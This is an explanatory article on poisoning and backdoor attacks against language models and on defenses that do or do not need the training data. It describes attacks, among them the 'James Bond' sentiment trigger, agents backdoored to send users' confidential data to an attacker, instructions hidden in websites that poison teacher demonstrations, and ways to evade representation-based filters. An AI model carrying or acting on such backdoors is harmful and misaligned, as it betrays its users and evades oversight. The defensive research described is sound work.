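# Poisoning Defenses With and Without Access to the Training Data

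## Poisoning, backdoors and what a defender may have access to

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them does what the attacker wants. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a file path. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

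Developers of large language models face this attack because they train on material they did not write, such as web pages, public datasets and text from users. There are two broad kinds of defense. A data-side defense needs the training examples, and often also a model trained on them. A model-only defense works without the data, using the trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or just its answers. Which kind a defender can use depends on what they have access to, and this differs a great deal between the people who build, adapt, check and use models.

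### An example from instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In a later stage, instruction tuning, it learns to carry out requests by training on pairs of questions and answers. Many people contribute to the datasets for this stage. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a malicious contributor could achieve. They chose an arbitrary trigger, the name "James Bond", and tried to make a model judge any text containing it as positive.

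The poisoned examples look like ordinary training data. Each consists of a text that mentions James Bond, a question about its sentiment and the answer "positive", even when the text is plainly hostile. With enough of these examples, the model learns a link between the name and the answer that outweighs everything else in the text. The link also spreads to tasks that the attacker did not poison. In the paper's illustration, a poisoned model is given a sentence saying that people who like James Bond films deserve to be shot, and answers that it contains no threat.

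The researchers trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and poisoned five of them. With 100 poisoned examples in total, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger, which came from thirteen tasks outside the training set. Accuracy on regular inputs did not drop.

A careful reader of the dataset might notice hostile reviews labeled "positive", so Wan and colleagues also tried examples with correct answers, choosing mildly positive texts that repeat the trigger. This attack is weaker: 100 examples produced a 55.6% misjudgment rate, and 400 produced 77.6%.

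Backdoors can also control actions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents, which are models that browse websites and call software tools on a user's behalf. They define a backdoor as a switch between two policies, where a policy maps what the agent observes, *o*, to what it does. If *t* is the trigger, then

- the agent follows the malicious policy π† when *o* contains *t*;
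- the agent follows the normal policy π* otherwise.

In the experiments, a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents send a user's confidential information to the attacker's server in over 80% of cases.

The same paper describes three ways to compromise a model. An attacker can supply poisoned fine-tuning data, or publish a base model that already has a backdoor and wait for others to fine-tune it. The third way requires no access to the dataset. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model's actions on live websites and use them as training examples for a cheaper model. An attacker who controls some of those websites can hide instructions in them, and the teacher's compromised actions then enter the dataset as if they were good demonstrations. When the backdoor comes from the base model, a defender will find nothing by searching the fine-tuning data, because that data is clean.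 The same is true when an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

### Five levels of access

Security researchers usually describe a defender's access with three labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defenses, uses "white-box" for a defender who has the data, the training process and the weights, "black-box" for one who can only send inputs and read outputs, and "gray-box" for everything in between. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, uses the same labels but classes trigger inversion, the search for a trigger starting from the model alone, as white-box. The labels are too coarse to show whether a defender has the training data, so dividing access into five levels is clearer.

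| What the defender can use | Who typically has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset before training | A developer assembling training data; a team about to fine-tune on a public dataset | Searching and filtering the examples |
| The dataset and the model trained on it | The same developer or team after training; outsiders, if the developer publishes both | Finding examples to which the model reacts unusually |
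| The weights and a reference model (a copy or relative known to be clean) | A company adopting a fine-tuned version of a model whose original it trusts | Comparing the two models |
| The weights alone | A company adopting an open-weight model that has no trusted relative | Examining the internals and searching for triggers |
| Answers to queries alone | A user of a commercial service; often an outside auditor | Questioning and testing |

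An auditor's place in this table depends on what the developer agrees to share, and a contract may give the auditor full access.

Having a trained model as well as the dataset can make a large difference to a defender. Wan and colleagues tried to find the poison they had inserted by looking for examples with a high loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example's answer. Mislabeled examples should have a high loss. Using a model that had not yet trained on the dataset, they had to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half of the poison. With a model that had gone through the data twice, they had to discard only 6.3%. After six passes the figure rose to 53.2%, because the model had learned the poisoned answers too. A defender who receives only the finished model with the data may therefore be worse off than one who can choose when to stop training.

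A reference model is useful only if it is clean. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model and compares it with the original. If the backdoor was already in the original, both models have it and the comparison shows no difference. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) considers two defenders: a trainer who has collected data from third parties and a recipient who gets a finished model and its parameters. The recipient may not have a trustworthy related model to compare it with.

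Whether defenders have a model's weights or only its answers affects which defenses they can use. A scanner for backdoored language models that Microsoft described in February 2026 requires the model files, so it cannot examine proprietary models that are available only through an online interface. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a person who has downloaded a model from a public repository but works only from its responses, and presents this as the realistic case. That person does have the weights, but the assumption fits people who lack the tools or expertise to inspect them and so can do less than their formal level of access suggests.

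A defense that needs no training data may still need other data. Abad and colleagues say that studies typically assume the defender has a small trusted set of clean examples, which serves as a baseline for spotting anomalies. Of the defenses they reviewed, nearly 60% work after training and 33% work during it. Defenses that act on the data before training, together with hybrid methods, made up less than 5%. Most of this research concerns image models, so the proportions may not hold for language models.

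### Open weights and open data

A company that runs a model on its own machines has the weights but may not be able to see the training data, since the developer decides separately whether to release each. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download and run it, and "open source" only if the release also includes the training data and code.

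Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example of the first kind. Anyone can download its 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that this Chinese model led all open-weight models on December 3, 2026, a month after its weights became public. Lambert lists the Kimi family under open weights only.

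Marin 67B-A2B "Snowball" is an example of the second kind. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced it in October 2026 as a model trained on ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with all the information needed to reproduce it made public. The released version came out of a chain of 14 models, joined by several rounds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging, and the project recorded the data and code behind each one. A defender could use this record to investigate at which stage a suspicious behavior first appeared. However, Feuer estimates that Snowball's performance is nine to fifteen months behind that of the leading open-weight models of similar size.

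Some releases, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, come with a good amount of their training data but not all of it, as Lambert notes. A defender who searches the published part and finds no poisoned examples has learned little about the rest. Complete releases remain unusual among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that provides the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes fully open models, similarly observed in November 2026 that researchers often have only the final weights, without the training data, the code or the intermediate versions of the model. A company that adopts a leading open model should therefore expect to work from the weights, perhaps with a reference model if it can find one.

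### Three questions a defense can answer

Two defenses that both claim to "detect backdoors" may be doing quite different jobs. A defense may answer one or more of these questions:

1. Is this example poisoned?
2. Is this model poisoned?
3. What is the trigger?

Only a defender with the dataset can ask the first question, but one who has just the model can still ask the other two. Abad and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting malicious samples from detecting a backdoor in a model, and they treat removing the backdoor as a further task. Microsoft designed its scanner to address the second and third questions. It looks for signs that separate backdoored models from clean ones, then returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

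An answer to one question does not settle the others. Poisoned data does not always produce a working backdoor. In the James Bond experiment, the model misjudged 92.8% of triggered texts after ten passes through the data, but only 21.4% after two passes with the same poisoned examples, although stopping at two reduced ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. A model can also have a backdoor when every example in the defender's dataset is clean, if the base model already had one.

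The trigger is often the most useful thing to know. With it, a defender can provoke the behavior, see what it does, and search the dataset (if there is one) for the examples that planted it. A defender who knows only that the model is poisoned can do little except stop using it or try to repair it without knowing what sets off the behavior.

### Error rates, and why rare poison is hard to find

The attack success rate, such as the 92.8% above, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behavior. It should be reported with a measure of the model's normal performance, since a backdoor that degrades that performance is easy to notice. Boisvert and colleagues therefore report both how often their agents complete the user's task and how often they leak data. Evaluations of defenses also need both measures, because a defense can suppress a backdoor by ruining the model.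 Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defense papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report accuracy on clean inputs.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. The items are training examples when the detector filters a dataset, and finished models when it scans models.

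If poison is rare, a detector can do well on both rates and still be of little use. Suppose a dataset has 10 million examples, of which 250 are poisoned, a number within the range that Wan and colleagues used against their much smaller training set. A filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples would find 0.90 × 250 = 225 poisoned examples, but it would also flag 0.01 × 9,999,750, or about 100,000, clean ones. Roughly one in 445 flagged examples would be poisoned.

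In general, if a fraction *p* of the dataset is poisoned, the share of flags that are correct is

TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When *p* is tiny, the false positives dominate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.002%.

Published tests seldom look like this. According to Abad and colleagues, the most common shares of poison in the literature are 1% and 5%. The same filter looks far better under those conditions:

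| Poisoned examples in 10 million | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.0025%) | 225 | about 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (1%) | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 500,000 (5%) | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |

The harm from false positives depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the data, which many developers could accept, but would leave 25 poisoned examples in place. Having people check each one is much harder to justify, because 100,000 examples at one minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours, and a checker may not recognize poison whose answers are correct. Removing only part of the poison may not stop the attack either. When Wan and colleagues deleted the 6.3% of their data with the highest loss, which included half of the poison, the retrained model still misjudged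 35.2% of the triggered texts.

The same arithmetic applies to scanning models. Suppose that one in a thousand models on a public repository has a backdoor, though the true share is unknown. With a scanner that has the same two rates, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, so a company deciding whether to reject a model needs to know how often the scanner flags clean ones. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss what their defense does when there is no backdoor.

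## Screening training examples by their representations

Poisoned examples can look ordinary to anyone who reads the dataset, but a model trained on them may process them unusually, because it predicts their label from the trigger rather than from the features that normally go with that label. Several defenses therefore examine each example's representation, the vector of internal activations that the model computes for it. All of them need the dataset, and the older ones also need a model trained on it.

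### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a method that later researchers still use as a baseline. They assume that the attacker adds mislabeled examples to the dataset but does not control the training. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) of the *n* examples that have it, using one of the model's later layers.
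3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each one, so that the vectors are centered on zero.
4. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction along which the centered representations vary most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · *v*)², its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Remove the highest scorers and train a new model on the rest.

Step 4 should work because the trigger alone is enough to predict the false label, so training strengthens the model's internal signal for it. All the poisoned examples contain this signal, which shifts their representations in the same direction, and *v* points along that direction if the shift is large.

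The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. They took images from one class, changed a pixel or drew a small shape on them, and added them to the dataset under another class's label. The table gives some of their results. Its last column is the share of triggered images that a model trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class, which is the lowest rate a defender could hope for.

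| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success rate before | Poisoned images left after removal | Attack success rate after retraining | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labeled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labeled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labeled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labeled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
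| Horses labeled "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest, which fits the idea that a strong backdoor needs a strong internal signal. Even with 57 poisoned images left, the retrained model had almost no backdoor. Running the same calculation on the raw pixels did not find the poison, so the defender needs the trained model.

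The defender must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every label, whether or not the label contains any poison. With a limit of 250, it would delete 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these would be poisoned, so at least 93% would be clean. Deleting clean images did not hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the defender cannot tell from the procedure whether there was an attack. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defenses, also criticizes the method for offering no practical way to infer whether a class contains a backdoor.

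### Why the poison rate matters

Suppose that a fraction ε of the examples with some label is poisoned. Let *d* be the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and let both groups have variance σ² in every direction. From the covariance formula in Tran and colleagues' proof, the variance of the combined data along the line joining the two averages is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)*d*².

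In every other direction, the variance is σ². If σ² = 1 and *d* = 6, the poisoned examples sit six standard deviations from the clean ones. At a poison rate of 5%, the variance along the line between the two groups is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, which stands out clearly. At 0.1%, it is 1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 36, or about 1.04.

A variance of 1.04 is too small to notice because a finite sample never has a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. If 5,000 clean representations have 64 dimensions each, chance alone will produce some direction with a variance of about (1 + √(64/5,000))² ≈ 1.24. The top singular vector will point along this accidental direction, and the filter will delete clean examples more or less at random. The poisoned examples are as far from the clean ones as before, but there are too few of them to affect the top singular vector.

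Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups whenever *d*² is at least 6σ²/ε. With σ² = 1, the required distance grows from about 11 at a 5% poison rate to about 77 at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a distance of 6 at a 5% poison rate would usually be enough in practice.

These formulas use the poisoning rate within one label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images made up about 5% of their label but only 0.5% of the whole dataset, so sorting the data by label makes the poison ten times more concentrated. A defender whose dataset has no labels can't concentrate the poison this way. For the earlier case of 250 poisoned examples among 10 million, the variance in this illustration would be 1.0009.

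Attackers also do not need a high poisoning rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, found that every attack it tested had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. In the illustration above, a 1% rate gives a variance of 1.36, only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

### Robust covariance and SPECTRE

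Clean representations vary more in some directions than in others. Pictures of birds, for example, may differ greatly in their backgrounds, and the top singular vector may then reflect backgrounds even if a fair number of the images are poisoned.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 125 images was enough for the attack to succeed 63% of the time. The defense failed when between about 64 and 256 images were poisoned. In that range the filter deleted clean images, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one with no defense. An attacker can also exploit the method's reliance on a single direction by dividing the poisoned images into groups, giving each group a different trigger pixel, and using all the pixels together after deployment. With two groups and a 10% poison rate, most of the poisoned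 images escaped the filter and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time.

SPECTRE whitens the representations, rescaling them so that the clean data has the same variance in every direction. This makes a modest shift caused by poison visible. Whitening with the covariance of the whole dataset would not help, because it would also shrink the variance along the poisoned direction to 1. The defender therefore has to estimate the covariance of the clean examples without knowing which ones are clean. Robust estimators can do this accurately when only a small part of the sample is corrupt and the rest roughly follows a normal distribution.

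These estimators need a number of examples on the order of the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, with only 5,000 images per label. The method therefore first reduces each representation to *k* dimensions, where a separate algorithm chooses *k*. If *k* is too small, the reduction may remove the poisoned direction, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable.

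After whitening, each example with representation *h* receives the score

τ = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)),

and Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data. The number α sets how much weight the leading directions receive. With α = 0 the score depends only on the length of *h*, and with an infinite α it depends only on the top direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. The next table shows how many poisoned images remained under each choice.

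| Trigger pixels, each in its own group | Poisoned images | Left with α = 0 | Left with α = 4 | Left with the top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the single-pixel test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every number of poisoned images tested. It works at poisoning rates of around 1% of a label's examples, where the original method is unlikely to work. Like that method, it needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

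### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which appeared in the same month as spectral signatures, offers a way to decide whether a class contains poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also begin by training on the suspect data. They group the last hidden layer's activations by label, reduce each vector to ten dimensions, and use *k*-means to divide each class into two clusters.

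Because *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender needs some way to judge them. The researchers propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** In their experiments, a class with 15% poison usually split into clusters of 15% and 85%. Clean classes split more evenly, although the most uneven split was 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other one. The score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all examples. A value near 1 means that the clusters are far apart.
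- **Reclassification.** The defender trains another model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean examples should mostly receive the label they had, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

Reclassification was the most reliable method. Its score is the number of examples that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, both far from the recommended threshold of 1. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. However, reclassification requires training a new model for the clusters being checked, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large.

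With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also made no errors on film reviews, where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the negative class. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* reports that activation clustering was not very effective on CIFAR-10, a dataset of harder images, when the trigger was a one-pixel change.

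A clean class can cause a false alarm if it has two natural subgroups. Suppose the label "negative" covers 1,000 honest reviews, 850 of films and 150 of restaurants, and the model represents the two topics differently. The clustering will probably separate them by topic. The smaller cluster would then contain 15% of the class, as in a 15% poisoning attack. If the average distance is 2 within a cluster and 5 between clusters, the silhouette score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6, far above the suggested threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. A defender who relies on these two tests would delete every negative restaurant review. Reclassification might correct the mistake, but not if nearly all the remaining restaurant reviews are positive, because the new model could then learn to label any restaurant review positive.

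Chen and colleagues tested for this problem by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. Clustering still found the poison with 99.9% accuracy, and the clean version of the merged class had a silhouette score of only 0.11. They argue that training doesn't require a model to learn differences within a class, but does require it to tell the poison's original class from the target class. Tran and colleagues got a similar result for spectral signatures after merging cats and dogs into "pets". These results are reassuring for models trained from scratch on the suspect data, but probably less so for a language model that already distinguishes many topics before fine-tuning.

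False alarms occur in other tests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared the silhouette scores of sets of clean images with those of sets that also included triggered ones. The scores largely overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

### Attacks that remove the separation

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume that poisoned and clean examples have different representations. An attacker who knows this can choose poison whose representations are similar to those of clean examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images do not show the trigger or have obviously wrong labels. The researchers ran spectral signatures on a class with 800 images and 100 poisoned ones, specifying which class to examine and setting the filter to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes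 it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

A more general attack comes from Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The attacker controls only the poisoned examples, as in the original threat model, but does not give all of them the target label. After adding the trigger to images from every class, the attacker labels each one as follows:

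- with probability 1 − η, it gets the target label;
- with probability η, it keeps its correct label.

If η is 0.5, for instance, half of the triggered images still have their true labels. A model that relied on the trigger alone would get these wrong, so the model has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image. The poisoned representations then stay closer to the clean ones.

The correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. The attacker compensates by using only faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger after deployment, which is strong enough to overcome the effect of those images. Different poisoned images contain different parts of the trigger, which keeps them from forming one compact cluster.

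On standard image datasets, these attacks bypassed existing defenses that rely on separation, while keeping a high success rate and hardly changing ordinary accuracy. Qi and colleagues include SPECTRE in this family of defenses. Its robust covariance estimate amplifies a small difference between poisoned and clean examples, but it cannot restore a difference that the attacker has removed. There are also proofs that, without further assumptions, poison can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

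### Filtering data for models that generate text

The methods above examine one label at a time, but most language model training data has no class labels. The correct output for a question is a sequence of words, which may be different for nearly every example. Without classes, the defender can no longer rely on the poison being concentrated within one class, as described earlier, and also has to compare examples that differ in many legitimate ways.

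A defender who has some trusted examples can compare the representations of other inputs with theirs. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, combines an input's distance from the average clean representation with a measure of how the input's representation changes between layers. The detector checks inputs while the model is in use and does not filter the training set, but its results show how much detection can depend on the model. In tests with 20% poison, it missed 0.4% of film reviews with a rare-word trigger in Qwen-2.5-3B and 32% in a Llama model of the same size. It wrongly flagged between 7% and 8% of clean reviews in both models.

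Another approach, a 2022 method called CUBE, trains a model on the suspect data and clusters the whole dataset at once by the model's last internal states. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested CUBE on question answering and found that it caught all the poisoned examples but also many clean ones. They wanted a feature that would separate the two groups better without training the model twice.

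**GraCeFul.** Their own method, GraCeFul, uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to predict that example better. It exists for any kind of output, so the method needs no class labels, and the defender can compute it with the original model before fine-tuning. The procedure is:

1. For each example, compute the gradient for the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
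2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites this grid of numbers as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. Keep only the smoothest 1/64 of them.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers.
4. Divide all the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

The choice of layer matters. When the researchers used weights in the first layer instead, the attack success rate stayed between 60% and 99%.

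The experiments tested GraCeFul on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using four question-answering datasets and three attacks. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or a combination of words in different parts of the input. Each attack poisoned 10% of the data. For Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate fell from 82–99% to zero in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. The filter found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA. About 40 poisoned examples remained in WebQA, too few in this case to create a working backdoor. The main experiments do not include an attack designed to evade the filter.

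**GradSentry.** Clustering has a weakness here that is familiar from activation clustering: GraCeFul discards the smaller of two clusters even if the dataset is clean. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by giving each example a score of its own. Their method also starts from the output layer's gradient and keeps an eighth of its rows and columns. It then computes the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions, and converts them into an entropy:

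*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16, where *p*ⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ.

The result is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all have equal shares. With four directions instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give 0.12. The researchers argue that a clean example mainly reinforces what the model can already do, while a poisoned one must also teach it the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter plots the scores of the whole dataset, finds the low point between two peaks, and removes every example that scores above it. If there are not two clear peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

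The main tests used Llama-2-7B with 10% poison and the same four datasets, and added a fourth attack whose trigger is a biblical writing style. The attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The entropy pattern also appeared in six other models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares the three filters on the rare-word attack. The paper directly reports the share of poisoned examples that were flagged. The share of flagged examples that were poisoned can be calculated from its F1 scores, which combine the two shares.

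| Filter | WebQA: poison found | WebQA: correct flags | FreebaseQA: poison found | FreebaseQA: correct flags | Clean examples removed when there is no poison (average of four datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 35% | 100% | 25% | 26.6% |
| GraCeFul | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.6% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 56% | 100% | 99.6% | 2.8% |

GraCeFul is the most precise filter when 10% of the data is poisoned, but it removed 48% of WebQA when the data was clean. A defender who does not know whether an attack has taken place would therefore have good reason to prefer GradSentry, which found all the poison at every rate from 1% to 90%. At rates of 5% or less, though, GradSentry's average F1 score fell to 82%, so around three in ten of the examples it flagged were clean.

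Real poison may be much rarer than 1%. The datasets in these tests had at most 5,000 training examples, so even the lowest rate meant several dozen poisoned ones. On clean data, GradSentry wrongly removed 0.06% of FreebaseQA and 10.6% of WebQA. At the lower rate, it would flag about 6,000 clean examples in the earlier dataset of 10 million. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only 4% of its flags would be correct. A developer could delete 6,000 examples with little loss, but at the WebQA rate GradSentry would flag over a million clean examples.

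Computing time is a smaller obstacle. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, so processing 10 million examples one at a time would take between two and six days. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) estimated training examples' influence on unsafe behavior by computing compressed gradients for 939,343 examples, which took about an hour on eight H100 processors. But Zhao and colleagues tested their filter only on fine-tuning data and left its use on pre-training data for later research.

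The researchers tested GradSentry against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the filter works. The attacker adds harmless sentences to the question and more of the legitimate answer before the malicious text, to try to make the gradient look normal. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. The researchers also describe, but did not carry out, a stronger attack that searches directly for poisoned text with low entropy that still creates a backdoor. This would be difficult because text cannot change in small continuous steps and every candidate requires a new gradient calculation, but the results do not rule it out.

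The kind of poison in these experiments may also have made detection easier. In the tests of both GraCeFul and GradSentry, the attacker always appended the same text to the correct answer, telling the user to click a malicious link. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model must predict. If only the answer counts, as is usual in instruction tuning, the number of answer tokens limits how many directions the gradient can have. Answers to trivia questions tend to be short, so some of the difference in entropy may come from the added text rather than the backdoor itself. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of their adaptive attack to the malicious ending, which dominated the gradient whatever else the attacker changed. The poisoned examples in the James Bond attack had no such ending, only ordinary labels like "positive" as answers, and neither group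 tested its filter on poison of that kind.

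## Tracing a bad behavior back to training examples

A defender can run a spectral filter such as GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, without knowing what the poison makes the model do. A defender who has already seen the model misbehave can use that evidence to look for the training examples that made the bad output more likely, which researchers call training data attribution. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which dates from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

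### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a particular output would change if the developer removed one example from the training set and trained again. Measuring the exact change for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs, but the influence function needs only the finished model and the data.

Let *z* be a training example and *q* the query, which is the bad output together with the input that produced it. If *L* is the loss, the influence score is

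*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

- **∇*L*(*z*)** is the gradient for the training example. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on *z*.
- **∇*L*(*q*)** is the gradient for the bad output. It shows which changes to the weights would make that output more or less likely.
- ***H*** is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the weights in place, so one example has little effect. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, corrects for this.

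The formula comes from giving *z* a little extra weight ε in training. The best parameters then shift by about −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), and multiplying this shift by ∇*L*(*q*) gives the change in the loss on *q*. Removing *z* from a dataset of *n* examples means setting ε to −1/*n*, so the loss on *q* should rise by *I*/*n*. Removing an example with a high positive score should therefore make the bad output less likely.

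The Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 2). Without the Hessian, A scores 10 and B scores 2. With it, A scores 10/100 = 0.1 and B scores 2/1 = 2, so B ranks higher.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill roughly 100 million terabytes, so large models need approximations. One of the most faithful, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 280 trillion entries to about 34 million. EK-FAC adds a further correction to K-FAC.

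The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse exists, a fix known as damping. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes move the result away from the effect of removing an example, which is what the defender wanted to know.

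A cheaper approach leaves out the Hessian and measures whether the two gradients point the same way:

score(*z*, *q*) = cos(∇*L*(*q*), ∇*L*(*z*)).

If the loss gradients for a training example *z* and the bad output point in similar directions, a training step on *z* also makes the bad output more likely. Ranking examples by the cosine between these gradients, which ignores their lengths, keeps a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. Defenders can also compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

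### The procedure and what it requires

A defender who uses attribution against poison would proceed as follows:

1. Record some inputs on which the model misbehaves, along with its outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of each of these queries and of every training example.
3. Rank the training examples by their scores.
4. Remove the highest scorers, checking them by hand if there are few enough.
5. Retrain the model and test it on new inputs, both for the bad behavior and for ordinary performance.

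The first step is the main obstacle, because a defender who has never set off the backdoor has no query to trace. Finding the backdoor is a separate task for behavioral audits. Attribution can therefore help investigate a known incident, but it can't replace routine screening.

If the incident reveals the trigger, a text search of the dataset may be enough to find the poisoned examples. Attribution is more useful when nobody can tell which part of a long input caused the behavior, or when the trigger is a topic or style that a text search would miss.

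Long outputs are also harder to trace. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025), Pan, Shi and colleagues found that tracing an entire harmful response gave poor results, because most of its words are harmless and their gradients outweigh those of the harmful words. They instead used known unsafe training examples as queries. To find these, a safety classifier picked out fewer than 200 candidates from a dataset of more than 40,000 examples, and people checked them. This method finds more poison that resembles what the defender has already found.

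### What it costs

Running a model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass that produces the gradient takes about four more. Computing one gradient for every example therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

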